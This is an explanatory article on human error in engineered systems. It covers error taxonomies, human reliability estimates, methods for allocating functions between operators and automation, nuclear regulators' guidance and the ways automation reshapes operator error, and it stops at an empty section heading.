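# Human error in complex engineered systems: task allocation, reliability analysis and error-tolerant design

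## What counts as human error and how engineers deal with it

Human factors engineering is the design of machines, procedures and workplaces to fit what people can and cannot do. Much of it concerns human error, such as using the wrong switch, forgetting a step or misreading an instrument. Engineers can partly predict how often people make such errors when they operate, maintain and supervise aircraft, reactors and process plants. *Human Reliability Analysis* (Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues, 2009) cites published estimates that human error contributes to over 90% of failures in the nuclear industry, over 80% in chemical plants and over 70% of aviation accidents.

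Figures like these depend on whose errors one counts. The same review included a survey of 61 failures in drinking water supply, in which the researchers found 172 separate faults. They classed 65 as human error, 62 as latent design errors, 39 as physical or environmental, and 6 as caused by consumers or third parties. The human share is 38% if only the first group counts, and 74% if it also includes design errors, which people make too.

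### Actions outside the limits

The usual engineering definition of human error comes from *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), which two analysts at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under this definition, an action is an error if it exceeds "some limit of acceptability", which depends on what the system needs. Swain's later definition, quoted in Kirwan's *A Guide to Practical Human Reliability Assessment* (1994), also includes failures to act, such as not opening a valve.

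Nobody does a task the same way twice, and most of the variation is harmless. Swain and Guttmann describe an operator who responds to an alarm in 2.3 seconds on one occasion and 3.1 seconds on the next. Neither response is an error if the plant allows ten seconds, but the slower one is an error if the plant allows only three, even though the operator did nothing unusual. An engineer can therefore reduce such errors either by making performance less variable or by widening the limits the system tolerates.

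The definition counts a person's action as an error if it falls outside the limits, whatever the reason, just as a pump fails if it delivers too little pressure. Swain and Guttmann defined error this way because people who start judging the character of whoever made the error find it hard to think clearly about a remedy. Character is also seldom the main cause. When technicians skip a written procedure, a manager who looks only at the technicians will blame carelessness, while one who looks at the work will nearly always find that the procedure is awkward to use. Swain and Guttmann still leave room for personal fault. If one technician keeps ignoring a well-written procedure that everyone else follows, a manager can fairly say that keeping the job depends on following it.

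Adhikari and colleagues object that errors are socially defined, since an act that looks reasonable to one person can look like a failure to another, and they prefer to speak of behaviour. Their objection is strongest when nobody set the limit until after the accident. Swain and Guttmann partly concede this. They call such limits "forensic", describe the reasoning behind them as usually circular, and rank them last in effectiveness among seven kinds of limit. The definition works well when a designer can state the limit beforehand, as a pressure, a position or a time.

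An error need not cause harm. If an operator spills coffee on the floor and misses the control panel by luck, Swain and Guttmann still count the spill as a "no-cost error" and want somebody to act on the warning. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses a narrower definition that covers only unintended actions that led to an undesirable outcome. The wider definition is more useful for design work, because near misses are far more common than accidents and can expose the same weak points.

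### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

A slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives the example of switching on the kettle when one meant to switch on the toaster. In an industrial case from HSE, a chemist calculating how much of an alkaline ingredient a reaction needed transposed two figures. The reaction ran with 70% of the required amount, overheated and exploded, destroying the plant. Nobody had been assigned to check the calculation.

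A lapse is a forgotten step. Reason's example is coming home to find a letter one meant to post still on the hall table. HSE describes an experienced tanker driver who had almost finished loading a flammable liquid when a telephone rang nearby. After about five minutes he closed the valves and went to answer it. When he came back, he drove off with the hose still connected, which broke the fixed pipework and released about a tonne of the liquid.

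A mistake is an error in which the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. For example, a driver may misjudge the room for overtaking. In another HSE case, an operator expected a tank to take about 30 minutes to fill, but someone had enlarged the inlet pipe without telling him. When the high-level alarms sounded, he ignored them because he thought the tank could not be full so soon, and it overflowed.

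A violation is a deliberate departure from the rules, such as driving a little over the speed limit. *Understanding human failure* (2012), a British construction industry forum's sheet for small firms, mentions scaffolders who work above four metres without clipping on their harnesses. Most violations are well-meant attempts to get the job done. HSE separates violations from errors, whereas Swain and Guttmann include them as "intentional errors" and exclude only malevolent acts. By the definition above, a violation is an error whenever it takes the system outside its limits.

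These categories matter because their remedies differ. HSE advises that more training does little to prevent slips and lapses, since they happen to skilled people doing familiar work, and that better design does more. Training based on good procedures does help prevent mistakes. The first thing to check after a violation is whether the rule is workable. Some errors fit more than one category, and an analyst who assigns only one may miss part of the remedy.

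These types rest on a distinction that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen drew between three levels of control. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) describes skill-based behaviour as smooth and automatic, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule or written procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to form a goal, work out a plan and test it against a mental model of the system. Slips and lapses occur mainly at the skill level, mistakes at the other two. People can find it hard to move up a level. No one had written a procedure for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. One operator later told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge in light of an emergency procedure, which was meant for accidents the designers had foreseen. Another said that the crew had still been trying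 to determine which procedure to follow.

### Active errors and latent conditions

An active error takes effect at once, and the person who makes it is usually at the controls. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, planners or managers left in the system earlier, and it can lie unnoticed for years until something triggers it. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 189 people by HSE's count, the active error was leaving port with the bow doors open. The latent conditions included commercial pressure on the crews and the lack of an effective system for reporting whether the doors were shut. Replacing the crew member responsible for the doors would have left both in place. HSE considers latent conditions at least as dangerous as active errors.

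Reason's well-known Swiss cheese model represents a system's defences as a stack of slices, with holes for their weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes line up. Adhikari and colleagues warn that the model can make people too confident in having many defences, because it leaves out how one weakness can produce another. They cite teams whose members were meant to check each other's work, but each wrongly assumed that someone else had done it.

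### Preventing an error and tolerating it

Engineers can try to prevent an error, or they can keep it from doing harm when it does happen. Swain and Guttmann describe devices of both kinds. A plastic guard over a reactor's shutdown button helps prevent an error by making the button harder to press by accident. A mechanical stop on a hoist keeps the load from crashing into the roof even if the operator keeps pressing the "up" button. The operator has still made the error, but the system tolerates it. Recovery falls between prevention and tolerance. Someone notices the error and corrects it in time, as when an operator turns the wrong switch and immediately turns it back.

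In the tanker case, a half-completed checklist in plain view might have reminded the driver about the hose. The installation lacked a drive-away protection device, which would have limited the damage when he forgot. Designers need to both prevent errors and limit their effects, because prevention will sometimes fail. However, Adhikari and colleagues cite some evidence that people take less care when equipment does more to protect against their errors.

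### Error probability

The human error probability is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities for that error. If technicians set a particular valve 1,000 times and leave it in the wrong position 3 times, the probability is 3/1,000, or 0.003. This is within the range of around 0.001 to 0.01 that Boring (2012) gives for skilled actions in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the usual 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.0006 to 0.009.

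The error probability then goes into a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines equipment failures and human errors into the probability of an accident. Each important human action becomes a branch point with two outcomes, here success at 0.997 and failure at 0.003. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years on average, the backup fails to start automatically on one such occasion in a hundred, and an operator must then start it by hand. If the operator's error probability is 0.003, the plant ends up without cooling 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.000003 times a year, or three times in a million years. If the error probability under stress is actually 0.03, the risk is ten times higher. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely the conditions in which the errors were counted match those in which the operator has to act.

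Adhikari and colleagues distinguish two uses of human reliability analysis. It can estimate the total risk, for a licensing decision for example, or show designers which errors deserve attention first. They think it is arguably most useful in design, where a rough ranking is enough.

### How the field developed

Sandia carried out the first human reliability analysis in the 1950s, when it studied errors with aircraft weapons systems, according to training slides from the NRC. In 1962, Swain presented THERP, a method for predicting error rates, and *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) set out its basics. Boring recounts that by 1975 Swain had applied THERP to reactors in a major US government study of their risk.

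The accident at Three Mile Island made human error an urgent subject. Operators failed to diagnose a valve that had stuck open, and HSE lists a poorly designed control panel, a hundred alarms and inadequate training among the reasons. The NRC's *Human Factors Issues* outlines the agency's programme, which covered staffing, training, procedures, control room design and human reliability. Swain and Guttmann's handbook on human reliability appeared in draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983.

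In the 1990s designers took up the subject more directly. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) applied the three levels of behaviour to displays and argued that displays should never force operators to reason harder than the task demands. Kirwan's 1994 guide offered tools for both analysing and reducing errors.

### The order of the work

The work has a natural order, although later steps regularly reopen earlier ones.

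| Step | What it involves | What can reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate | Deciding which functions go to people, to automation or to both | An estimate shows that nobody could do the task reliably |
| Describe | Setting out the resulting tasks, action by action | New equipment or a new procedure changes the task |
| Identify | Finding the errors that each action allows, and their consequences | A near miss reveals an error that nobody had listed |
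| Estimate | Judging how likely each error is, and how likely someone is to catch it | Operating records supply real counts |
| Set requirements | Stating what the system must do when a named error occurs | Operators find a way around the safeguard |
| Manage what remains | Covering the remaining risk with procedures, training and supervision | An inspection finds that people skip the checks |
| Investigate | Finding out what happened after an accident or near miss, and why | A similar event happens again |

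In the ninth step of Swain and Guttmann's ten-step procedure, the analyst suggests changes to the system, and in the tenth evaluates them by repeating the first nine. The repetition is necessary because a safeguard also changes the task and can make new errors possible. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note for industry, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres and sees the flow stop at 3,400 because the overfill protection has cut in. The driver has checked the compartments, suspects a faulty probe or pump, and is tempted to override the protection without checking further. That error was not possible before the protection was installed, so an analyst who recommends such a device has to describe the loading task again and look for the errors it now allows.

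## Dividing the work between people and machines

Function allocation is the decision about whether people, machines or both will carry out each of a system's functions. A function is something the whole system has to achieve, such as removing heat from a reactor or holding an aircraft at its assigned altitude, whether a person or a machine does it. The allocation determines what work operators do, which in turn affects the errors they can make and the displays, procedures and training they need.

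Designers usually have to choose which tasks to automate early and with little evidence. Dearden's *Allocation of Function in early systems design* summarises research sponsored by the aerospace company BAE Systems. A project can spend years and millions of pounds between making a decision about automation and building the first simulator or prototype in which anyone can try it. By then a change may cost so much that the project keeps a poor allocation and tries to make up for it with procedures and training.

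### The procedure

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, divides allocation into four steps. The design team identifies the functions, sets criteria for allocating them, allocates them, and checks the result.

The team identifies the functions by starting with the goals of the whole system and breaking them down to the control of a single valve, pump or measured quantity. The list has to cover start-up, maintenance, testing and accidents as well as normal running, because a function that needs nobody on an ordinary day may need three people during a repair. Most teams inherit a list from an earlier plant, but the regulator expects them to check that it is complete and not to assume that the old allocation is still right.

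The team sets its criteria before allocating tasks because otherwise it could choose criteria that favour what it has already decided. The regulator warns inspectors about several other biases, such as picking the cheapest option or whatever a commercial product offers. Perhaps the most dangerous is assuming that because no machine can do a job reliably, an operator can.

Law, physics or response time sometimes determines whether a person or a machine must perform a function. Aviation law gives the pilot in command the final say over the flight, and nobody can work in a space with lethal radiation. The British regulator's principle is that safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes, and should then need no human action. In the cooling example in the previous section, an operator had to start the backup by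 hand when the automatic start failed. Under this principle, a designer could not normally rely on that operator if the plant needed cooling within 15 minutes.

For the remaining functions the team needs options, and the choice is rarely just a person or a machine. The regulator gives seven examples:

1. A person controls the equipment by hand, on the spot.
2. A person controls it by hand from a distance.
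3. A person controls it from a distance through technology that amplifies the inputs or keeps them within limits.
4. A person notices the need to act and starts an automatic sequence.
5. The technology detects the need and advises the operator, who permits the action or carries it out.
6. The technology acts, and informs the operator when it starts and when it finishes.
7. The technology acts in the background without the operator being aware of it.

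The same guide advises against automation that works or fails silently, so a team that chooses the seventh option will need to justify it.

The team then tries the options in scenarios. A scenario is a concrete episode of use, with particular people, equipment, tasks and conditions, and a good one puts strain on whatever the design changes. *THEA*, a guide by Fields, Harrison and Wright to analysing human error early in design, gives the example of a new aircraft with two crew members where the old one had three. The scenario is an emergency in which the missing flight engineer would have been especially busy. *Spot the difference*, a study of an airliner with a single pilot, likewise uses take-off because the two pilots normally have a great deal to do together at that point.

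Designers can test a division of tasks before they have a simulator. In *Analysing Dynamic Function Scheduling Decisions*, Loer, Hildebrandt and Harrison modelled a workshop in which ten boxes arrive on a conveyor, one every two time units, and go to either of two paint stations. The automatic process takes five units to paint a box, while an operator painting by hand takes two. A spray nozzle fails by its fourth box, and the operator can either replace it for four tokens or repair it for free in 24 units. The researchers used a model checker, a program that searches every sequence of events the model allows. Painting by hand was fastest, at 22 units, compared with 29 for automatic painting at both stations. When the operator did not have enough tokens for new nozzles, hand painting took 44 units and an automatic schedule took 50.

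The workshop also shows how much the answer depends on the criteria. Output was 22 units with either one station or two, but with two stations the operator had to replace one nozzle instead of two and kept six tokens instead of two. The figures overstate how well hand painting would perform, because the search always finds the best sequence of actions available to the operator, while a real operator would tire and make slips.

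The team should record the reasons for its decision and the criteria that mattered most, because somebody may have to reopen the decision years later. The Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference site for designers, describes a procedure that treats the first allocation as provisional. The team evaluates it for safety, performance, cost, job satisfaction and acceptance, revises it, and evaluates it again. If the later error analysis shows that an operator would probably fail at a task, the team can change the task, add a safeguard, or take the function away from the operator.

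### Rival principles

The procedure does not include a method for choosing between options. In his chapter of Sandom and Harvey's *Human Factors for Engineers* (2004), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes three principles for making this choice, which he calls left-over, compensatory and complementarity.

Under the left-over principle, designers automate whatever they can and give people the rest. Machines do routine work quickly and consistently, and an operator cannot make a slip in a task that no longer exists. The principle also suits the British regulator's general aim of depending as little as possible on human action to keep a plant safe. But designers can most easily automate work that they can specify exactly, so people get the rare, awkward and poorly understood cases. People must also watch the automation and take over when it reaches its limits, which they do badly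 for reasons the next section covers. Somebody also has to inspect, test and repair the automation, and that can be harder than the task it replaced.

The compensatory principle gives each function to people or machines, whichever does it better. It goes back to a list of 11 comparisons in a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. In that list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

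A team can apply the Fitts list in an afternoon. A 1997 review of allocation methods by Older, Waterson and Clegg found that practitioners used the list or a variant of it more than any other technique. But it has serious limitations. It considers functions one at a time, although a person who can do each of ten functions may be unable to do all ten together. It omits fatigue, motivation, cost and dependencies between tasks. It can also become outdated, and *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation* notes that computers and artificial intelligence are almost certain to change the entries in each column. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list.

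Defenders of the Fitts list answer that critics have mistaken its purpose. The defenders treat it as a scientific theory of how designers allocate functions, and argue that such a theory should be plausible, consistent, simple, general and accurate but need not cover every variable. As the list predicts, designers generally give machines the routine work of collecting data and controlling processes, and leave diagnosis and planning to people. The defenders also point out that Fitts and his co-authors anticipated many of the later objections. Fitts and his colleagues advised great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and they expected pilots who relied too much on the autopilot to lose some of their skill.

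This is a good defence of the list as a description of what designers do. It is less helpful to a team deciding how to divide tasks, because a rule can predict designers' choices and still lead to a poor design. Some of the designers whose choices match the list may have been following it. The list is most useful for ruling out obviously wrong options, such as asking a person to repeat an exact movement thousands of times.

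Under the complementarity principle, designers judge people and machines together, by whether the combination can keep control of the process under varied conditions, including unforeseen ones, and whether the people can maintain their skills over the years. The strongest argument for this approach is that automation changes what people do, so a designer cannot simply replace one component with another. Dekker and Woods (2002) take this argument furthest in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, and they want developers to stop asking who does what and work on making automation a good team player.

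Hollnagel also shifts the focus from allocating functions to human–machine co-operation. But an engineer still has to decide whether a particular valve will open automatically, and advice to support co-operation does not settle that. Sheridan, an engineer who helped to develop the idea of levels of automation, has pointed out that nobody has yet defined such co-operation in terms that people can use. Complementarity is therefore better as a standard for judging a whole design than as a rule for each choice. A team can use the Fitts list to rule out bad options and then ask whether the tasks left for the operator make a job that a person can do well.

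### Stages and levels of automation

Designers who divide a function between people and a machine need a way to describe how much of it the machine will do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each stage can be automated to a different level. In airliner collision avoidance, for example, the first three stages are highly automated. The system detects nearby aircraft, calculates whether one is a threat and selects a climb or a descent. The last stage is mostly manual, because on most aircraft a pilot flies the manoeuvre.

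For the decision stage they use a scale of ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
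| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects that |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for error analysis because it changes what happens when a distracted operator misses the message. At level 5 the action is not carried out, so the operator has made an error of omission, while at level 6 the action goes ahead even if it is unwanted.

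To apply the model, the team picks a stage to automate and a provisional level of automation, then considers the likely effects on the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, trust and skill. If those are acceptable, the team considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. After either step, the team may go back and choose a lower or higher level. High levels of decision automation are easiest to justify when the risk is low or when a person would not have time to respond.

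Practitioners have found the categories hard to apply. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* notes that even experts can disagree about where one stage ends and another begins, and that a high level of automation at the action stage can create a new supervision task. *A systematic treatment of supervision for use in function allocation* (Dearden, 2002) addresses the supervision problem with a framework called IDA-S. It describes a function in terms of information, decision, action and supervision, so the design team has to state who supervises whom.

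Predicting performance from the levels is more doubtful. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a frustrating discrepancy between the models' predictions and real-life results. They recall that Fitts called in 1951 for research that would let designers compare people and machines on the same task, and that 35 years later methods still assumed such data existed. The stages and levels are a good vocabulary for describing options, but a team should not use them to predict how the operator will perform.

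### The York method

*Allocation of Function: scenarios, context and the economics of effort* (2000), by Dearden, Harrison and Wright at the University of York, sets out a method meant to take account of context and effort when dividing work between people and machines. The "economics" refers to two scarce resources, the operator's attention and the development team's time and money, which should go where they do the most good. The method therefore relies on relative judgements, such as which of several functions demands most of the operator in a given scenario.

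*Automating functions in multi-agent control systems* (Harrison, Johnson and Wright, 2002) presents a later version as a two-step decision procedure. The procedure starts with a list of functions, a set of scenarios, and a description of each person's role.

In the first step, the team considers how closely each function in each scenario belongs to the person's role and how hard it would be to automate. A function that is separate from the role and easy to automate becomes a candidate for full automation. For a pilot flying alone, keeping the fuel balanced between the tanks is a likely example. Choosing where to land after an engine failure is central to the pilot's role and hard to automate fully, so it stays with the pilot, perhaps with help. Many functions fall between these two cases.

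In the second step, the team writes several partly automated options for the functions in between. One option, often the way people do the work now, serves as a baseline. The team judges how much each alternative would improve performance or reduce workload in each scenario, and weighs that against the cost and technical risk of developing it. For example, if the pilot has to retune the radio several times during an approach, a system that fills in the next frequency and waits for the pilot to accept it might save nearly as much effort as one that retunes by itself, at much lower cost and risk. An expensive option that reduces the pilot's workload only in quiet periods will score badly.

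The team then compares results across scenarios. If an option helps in one scenario and does harm in another, the team can look for a compromise or let the allocation change during operation, which engineers call dynamic or adaptive allocation. This is much harder to design because everyone involved has to know who is doing what at any moment. The NRC found relatively few guidelines for allocating tasks in adaptive systems.

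The York method's main advantage over the Fitts list is that it judges each function together with the others that compete for the same person's attention. However, its results depend on the scenarios chosen, and a team that leaves out the rare, most difficult situations will make the allocation look better than it is. The ratings also rely on expert judgement. Harrison and colleagues reported only preliminary evaluations, in aviation and naval settings.

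A NATO group reviewed human engineering techniques between 1988 and 1991 and found that those for function allocation were the weakest. Beevis and Essens (1997) report in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation* that a workshop held to improve these techniques found no new ones, and that the approach had not changed significantly in three decades. The workshop recommended testing allocations as early as possible, using computer models, prototypes or simulators with people in them. This advice is still sound, because several of the most important faults appear only once the work is under way.

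### Testing a finished allocation

Before looking at the allocation as a whole, a team should check that each person and machine can do every function assigned to them in the conditions where it will be needed. An autopilot that can hold an altitude in clear air may not be able to do so with ice on its sensors.

A person may be able to do each task but not all of them at once, and average workload can hide this. Automation usually lowers the average but can create sudden peaks. When an air traffic controller changes an aircraft's route at short notice, for example, the crew may have to reprogram the flight management system while they answer the controller and find new charts. The team should therefore draw up a timeline for the busiest scenarios. Long periods with almost nothing to do also count against an allocation, since people's attention drifts from the process they are supposed to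 supervise.

Each person's tasks should also form a coherent job. Functions belong together if they use the same information or serve a goal the person can recognise. Splitting functions that are physically linked creates extra work. If a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch by hand while an automatic throttle controls its speed, each change in speed disturbs the pitch, which the pilot then has to correct. The functions left over after automation can fail to form a coherent job even if the workload is modest.

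Responsibility needs to match authority. Organisations and courts generally hold people responsible for outcomes even when automation carries out the function. An operator who cannot tell whether the automation is right can only trust it or ignore it, and investigators may later call either choice human error. For every automated function, a team should be able to name the person who answers for it and show that this person has the information, time and controls to overrule it. If it cannot, the team should change the design or move the responsibility.

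Finally, every allocation adds co-ordination work. People have to pass on information, wait for another person or machine to finish, check what it did and deal with its interruptions. The original list of functions doesn't include these tasks, and the amount of co-ordination depends on how the work is divided. On many airliners the flight management system controls nearly the whole flight path, but a pilot still enters the target altitude each time the air traffic controller issues one. The pilot has to hear, set and check each new altitude, and sometimes gets it wrong. A team comparing allocations should add these tasks to each person's timeline before judging the workload.

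*Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation* offers metrics for eight issues in dividing work between people and machines, including workload and the stability of the work environment. Researchers can take these measurements from computer models, realistic simulations with people, or real operations.

### What nuclear regulators ask for

In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff review an applicant's work against NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*. The current version, Revision 3, dates from 2012. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) gives its definition of function allocation as assigning responsibility for functions to personnel, automation, or a combination of them. The applicant first analyses what the plant must do to stay safe, then explains who or what will do it.

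Revision 3 calls for a structured, documented method that the applicant keeps up to date as the design develops. The applicant must give the technical basis for each allocation. It must also count monitoring automatic systems, detecting their failures and taking over from them as part of the staff's work, and describe the staff's overall role across all functions. These requirements cover what the left-over principle usually misses, but the research behind them is old. The NRC's detailed guidance on how to allocate functions dates from 1983, and the 2025 work aims to update the technical basis. Idaho National Laboratory (2024), a US government laboratory, reviewed the American guidance together with the international standard for control rooms, IEC 61839.

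The fifth issue of the British guide dates from May 2023, and the next major review is due in May 2028. The Office for Nuclear Regulation rebuilt the guide around the British edition of the same international standard. It is advice to inspectors, and a plant's operator may use another method if it can show that the method is good enough. Inspectors should challenge an allocation that rests only on a list of what people and machines are best at. They should also closely examine any function assigned to a human operator that requires rapid processing of large amounts of data, high repeatability, or recovery within a short time.

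Security functions can conflict with safety functions. The regulator gives the example of an automatic access system that keeps intruders out of a vital area but, during a serious fault, could also keep out the operators who need to get in and make the plant safe. Two teams that each looked only at their own function would probably miss the conflict. For a new reactor control room, the regulator expects trials with the complete system, including the staff, training and procedures, followed by monitoring in service, because some problems appear only in real use.

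Both regulators examine the reasoning behind an allocation but, for most functions, do not prescribe a single answer. The record of that reasoning is therefore very important. The British principles more openly favour engineered protection, especially when time is short.

### A burning engine under two allocations

Fields and colleagues describe a four-engined patrol aircraft that is photographing a fishing vessel from 200 feet above the sea. To save fuel it is flying on engines 2, 3 and 4. Birds strike the right side, engines 3 and 4 fail, and the crew get fire and failure warnings. Engine 2 alone may not keep the aircraft up, so the crew have to restart engine 1 while they deal with the fires. If the aircraft sinks at, say, 500 feet a minute, it will reach the water in 24 seconds.

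Under the first allocation, one pilot applies full power on engine 2 and tries to restart engine 1. The other follows the fire drill for engine 3, closing its throttle, shutting off its fuel and firing an extinguisher, and then repeats the drill for engine 4. At an assumed three seconds a step, the three steps for each of the two engines take 18 seconds in total. The second allocation is hypothetical and sits at level 7 of the scale above. The automation performs the same steps on any engine with a fire warning and then informs the crew.

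| | The crew carry out the drill | The automation shuts the engines down |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | The drill takes 18 of the 24 seconds and fully occupies one pilot | The drill takes a few seconds, and the second pilot can help with engine 1 |
| Errors made possible | Shutting down engine 2, the only one still working; forgetting part of a drill; spending too long deciding | Shutting down a healthy engine after a false warning or a wiring mistake in maintenance; the crew misjudging which engines they still have |
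| Who can recover | The other pilot, if he or she is watching; the crew can reopen a throttle at once but cannot take back an extinguisher shot | The crew, but only after they notice, and a restart may take longer than the time left |

The drill also contains a conflict that neither allocation removes. Shutting down a burning engine gives up any thrust it still produces, and at 200 feet that thrust may be what keeps the aircraft out of the sea. Two pilots can weigh the fire against the height, though Fields and colleagues warn that discussing it could delay the decision too long. The automation here would resolve the conflict the same way every time. The British nuclear principle on fast-acting faults would strongly support automation, since 24 seconds is far less than 30 minutes. But the principle suits plants in which the automatic action reliably leads to a safer state, and an aircraft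 low over water with one engine running may have no such action.

Fields and colleagues found a further weakness in the manual drill. The screen shows the steps for one emergency at a time, so when the pilot switches to engine 4, the reminder to finish the remaining steps on engine 3 disappears. This suggests an option between the two, in which the display keeps both unfinished drills in view and the automation runs the three steps after a pilot has selected and confirmed the engine. The crew would still make the decision, the drill would take less time, and the crew would be less likely to forget a step. They could still confirm the wrong engine, so the design would need to make engine 2 hard to select by mistake.

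Even this comparison leaves out most of the possible errors. *Predicting and mitigating failures on the flight deck* applied a systematic error analysis to the handling of a bird strike on an engine and identified more than 200 possible failures. A team that has chosen an allocation from three rows of a table should expect to reconsider it after a similar analysis.

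## How automation changes the operator's errors

Automating a task removes the slips and lapses of doing it by hand, but the operator can now miss a machine failure, follow the machine when it is wrong, misunderstand what it is doing, or take over too late. The team dividing the work between operator and machine has to compare these new errors with the ones automation removes.

Suppose a person working by hand gets a task wrong once in 100 attempts, while a machine fails at it once in 1,000 and its supervisor misses half of the failures. The error rate with the machine is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, a twentieth of the manual rate. If the machine instead fails once in 50 and the supervisor misses 70% of the failures, the error rate is 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, which is worse than working by hand. A more reliable machine also gives the supervisor less reason to watch and less practice at dealing with failures,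 so the share of missed failures tends to rise.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation changes the operator's errors, mainly with examples from process plants. Designers make errors too, but those who think of operators as unreliable tend to follow the left-over principle, which leaves the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

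People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer works faster and weighs more variables than operators can, they cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. They have little basis for that judgement if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

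Operators who only watch also lose their skill. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has watched an automated plant for years may control it like a beginner. When the output swings, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was wrong. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. Bainbridge mentions a concern that early automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which the next generation would not have.

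An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

These problems combine when operators have to take over from the automation, usually because something is wrong and unusual actions are needed. They then need to be more skilled and less busy than average, but they are likely to be out of practice and overloaded. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely get to practise on the real plant.

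The paper bases its argument on earlier studies. It does not measure how large these losses are or show that automation makes plants less safe overall. It does imply that more automation should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when a person has to take over, and researchers can test this.

### Missed failures, over-reliance and mode confusion

Even an attentive operator can miss a fault when automation compensates for it. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a warning from an American committee on the safety of private and other non-airline flying that an autopilot holding heading or altitude can conceal ice on the wings, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor. As one wing tank becomes heavier than the other, for example, the autopilot applies more and more control to keep the wings level, and the pilot sees only steady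 flight. If the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the pilot suddenly has to control an aircraft that tends to roll. The committee counts automation as one of several contributors to the roughly 40 accidents a year in which such aircraft fly into the ground under control.

Over-reliance is a different problem, because the operator may have all the information needed to see that the machine is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people favouring a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. If a system has been right 99 times, an operator who skipped all 99 checks saved effort and suffered no harm. The operator may then make an error of omission, doing nothing because no alert sounded, or an error of commission, following bad advice. People can also rely on a machine too little. Bainbridge describes a study in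 which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had the added work of checking the computer.

Mode confusion happens when the operator is wrong about which mode, or setting, the automation is in. The same input can have different effects in different modes, and some systems change mode without a direct command. In 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines flight approaching San Francisco expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed. When the pilot pulled the thrust levers back to idle, the automatic throttle switched to a mode in which it did not control speed. The aircraft slowed and struck a sea wall, and three passengers died. Of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron documented in 2019, 38% involved someone selecting the wrong mode or disconnecting the system by accident. The list contains only flights that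 went wrong, so it does not show how common such errors are in ordinary flying.

Unsafe events can occur even when automation performs as designed, so looking only for broken equipment can miss the problem. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows the automation's state and behaviour, including in these cases. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists hidden modes, automatic systems that work against each other, and automation that conceals a failed component among automation failures. A team that considers only a complete loss of automation will overlook all three.

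### Experiments on the degree of automation

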